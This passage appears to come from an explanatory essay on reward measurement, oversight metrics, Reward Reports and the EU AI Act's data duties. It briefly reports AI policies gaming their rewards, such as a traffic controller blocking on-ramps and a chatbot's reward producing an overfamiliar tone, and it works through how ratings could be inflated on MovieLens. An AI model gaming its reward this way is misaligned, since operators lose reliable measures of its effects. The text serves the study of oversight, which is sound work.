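Slow or expensive measurements leave gaps between samples, so operators also track quantities that the policy isn't trained to improve, which Gilbert and colleagues call oversight metrics. In their example, a traffic controller is rewarded for steady speeds and safe gaps between cars, and operators also track the longest time any vehicle spends in the area. This metric would have revealed the problem with the simulated policy that raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, as long as the area included the ramps.

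An oversight metric can detect only the kinds of harm that someone thought to track. It also loses some of its independence if engineers keep using it to choose between versions. A team that tests 100 versions and keeps the one with the fewest complaints may choose a version that hides the complaint button. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lost their independence when the company made them part of the reward.

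### Reward Reports

A check is most useful when people know what the number was supposed to measure and when the instrument last changed. Reward Reports are meant to keep that information in one place. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed them as part of outside oversight for systems in safety-critical areas, so that third parties could audit design choices and courts could consider them. A later paper turned the idea into a six-part template covering the system's details, aims, affected people, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

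The implementation part contains the four measurement questions, which cover instruments, consistency, validity and bias. Other questions are about whether the pipeline reweights, filters or discards data, and whether data sources have changed.

The maintenance part sets a schedule for revisiting the answers and lists update triggers, which are events that call for an earlier revision. For example, an oversight metric might cross a safety threshold, or a group with the power to demand an audit might do so. The designers record each revision in a change log, with its date, the reason for it and what they learned. Gilbert and colleagues regard the change log as the main difference from earlier documents such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time.

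### Four example reports

The fullest use of the change log is in a report on a hypothetical deployment. It imagines that California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a system developed with the Project Flow simulator to smooth traffic at a motorway exit by advising self-driving cars. The reward is

25 − |25 − average speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in gaps between cars)

Speeds are in metres per second, and a gap counts as short if it is under one second. Readers can use the published formula to work out which measurement errors matter. In slow traffic, overstating the average speed by 1 metre per second adds 1 to the reward, while overstating one short gap by 0.2 seconds adds only 0.02.

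The report lists lidar, radar and cameras as the sensors, and names blocked cameras and extreme weather as possible sources of bias. It proposes comparing readings across vehicles and mixing sensor types so that one can compensate for another. These measures are useful, although a storm could affect several sensors at once.

In the imagined change log, Caltrans notices in April 2021 that the controller is slowing diesel vehicles and adds a count of them to the oversight metrics. In May, officials see diesel traffic at the exit fall significantly but change nothing. In June, nearby residents complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles avoiding the exit, and the cities call an emergency meeting. The metric showed the drop, but nobody had decided in advance how large a drop would require action.

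The report on BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, leaves the measurement questions blank but includes relevant doubts under a different heading. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest version's messages and marked about 1% as off topic, so the feedback may capture only exceptionally good or bad replies. Users also had no specific option for reporting a reply that was accurate and on topic but off-putting. Outside researchers wrote the report with help from Meta's team, and Meta had not published a retraining schedule or said what would cause it to withdraw the chatbot. The blank answers therefore don't show that Meta's engineers had never considered the questions.

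The report on MovieLens, the film-recommendation site, is much more detailed. It says that the displayed predicted rating may influence the rating a user gives, and that timestamps record when people rate a film, not when they watch it, which makes it hard to tell whether a recommendation led to the viewing. The ranking formula gives 10% of the weight to a film's popularity, measured by its ratings over the previous ten days, but the report's answer about measurement covers only the star ratings.

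The site's change log also helps to interpret old data. In November 2014 the site removed the legend explaining the stars, replaced the drop-down menu, and let users choose between recommenders. Broad trends in the ratings stayed the same, which the report mentions as evidence about the legend, but the log shows that the site made other changes at the same time.

The report on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has only two sentences on measurement, which are about the range of observations, from a full game board to screen images, and the lower efficiency of learning from pixels. The report doesn't discuss bias, though the omission matters less for chess, where the rules define a win and a program can recognise one without error.

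These examples show what a Reward Report can contain, but they are weak evidence that writing one helps a company find problems. Project Flow's deployment is imaginary, and the MovieLens example reconstructs the system's history from a published account. A fair test would follow teams that keep such reports while their systems run, and check whether they find faults sooner than other teams.

### European law

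The EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and some medical devices. Most film recommenders and coding assistants fall outside that class. The current rules on data, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, require developers to state their assumptions about what "the data are supposed to measure and represent". Developers must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

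The first duty would apply to software like the health-cost program if a company offered it as a high-risk system in Europe. Its developers would have to write down that they were using cost as a measure of need, which would give an auditor a specific assumption to test and challenge.

The European Commission's *Article 15* also covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must address any loops that remain. This requirement fits the patrol problem well, but it is less clear whether it covers a policy that exploits a fault in its reward without biasing later observations. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness.

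Neither duty applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027. Orrick links the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

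Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear from the wording whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, an important question for systems that keep learning. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The same law addresses an obstacle to finding differential error. A hospital can't discover that an oximeter works less well for Black patients unless it has data on race or skin colour, which privacy law restricts. Developers may now use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do, provided they protect the data and delete them afterwards. This permission also covers systems that aren't high-risk, but it doesn't require their developers to look for bias.

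### How much should operators publish?

Users and outside researchers sometimes find measurement problems that operators miss. ChatGPT's users complained about its overfamiliar tone before OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward, and researchers outside the manufacturer found the racial bias in the health-cost scores. Outsiders can find such problems without documentation, but they could look in the right places sooner if they knew what the reward measured and when it changed.

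Documentation takes staff time, and an outdated report can mislead readers. Cursor can release several versions of its model in a day, so a full report on each would be impractical. Documentation takes less time if software records every change of instrument and people revise the report only on a schedule or after a trigger. The EU law allows smaller companies to submit a simplified form.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Meta altered the figures in its account of testing proxies but kept their relative sizes, so readers could still follow the reasoning. A regulator or auditor may need the real numbers, and can receive them in confidence. Under the AI Act, for example, developers prepare technical documentation for authorities and official assessors. Researchers and users then depend on how well those bodies do their work.

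Publishing a formula can also help people manipulate it. MovieLens gives 90% of the weight to a film's rank by predicted rating and 10% to its rank by recent popularity, with both ranks running from 0 to 1. If a studio paid people to rate its film and this raised the film's popularity rank from 0.2 to 0.9, the film's score would rise by 0.07. Among 30,000 films, that equals a rise of about 2,300 places in the ranking by predicted rating. Few studios have reason to manipulate MovieLens, which is a small research site, but a shop or a large video platform would be a more likely target.

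Secrecy offers only limited protection against gaming, since video makers learned to use misleading thumbnails by watching which videos got views. The date on which a rating form changed, the share of records that the pipeline discards, and the results of a random audit all help outsiders interpret a system's numbers without showing anyone how to raise a score. There is therefore a strong case for publishing them, but exact weights and the details of fraud filters are better left to auditors. A dated note about the rating labels might have settled whether Netflix's scale changed in early 2004, which Koren could not determine from 100 million ratings.
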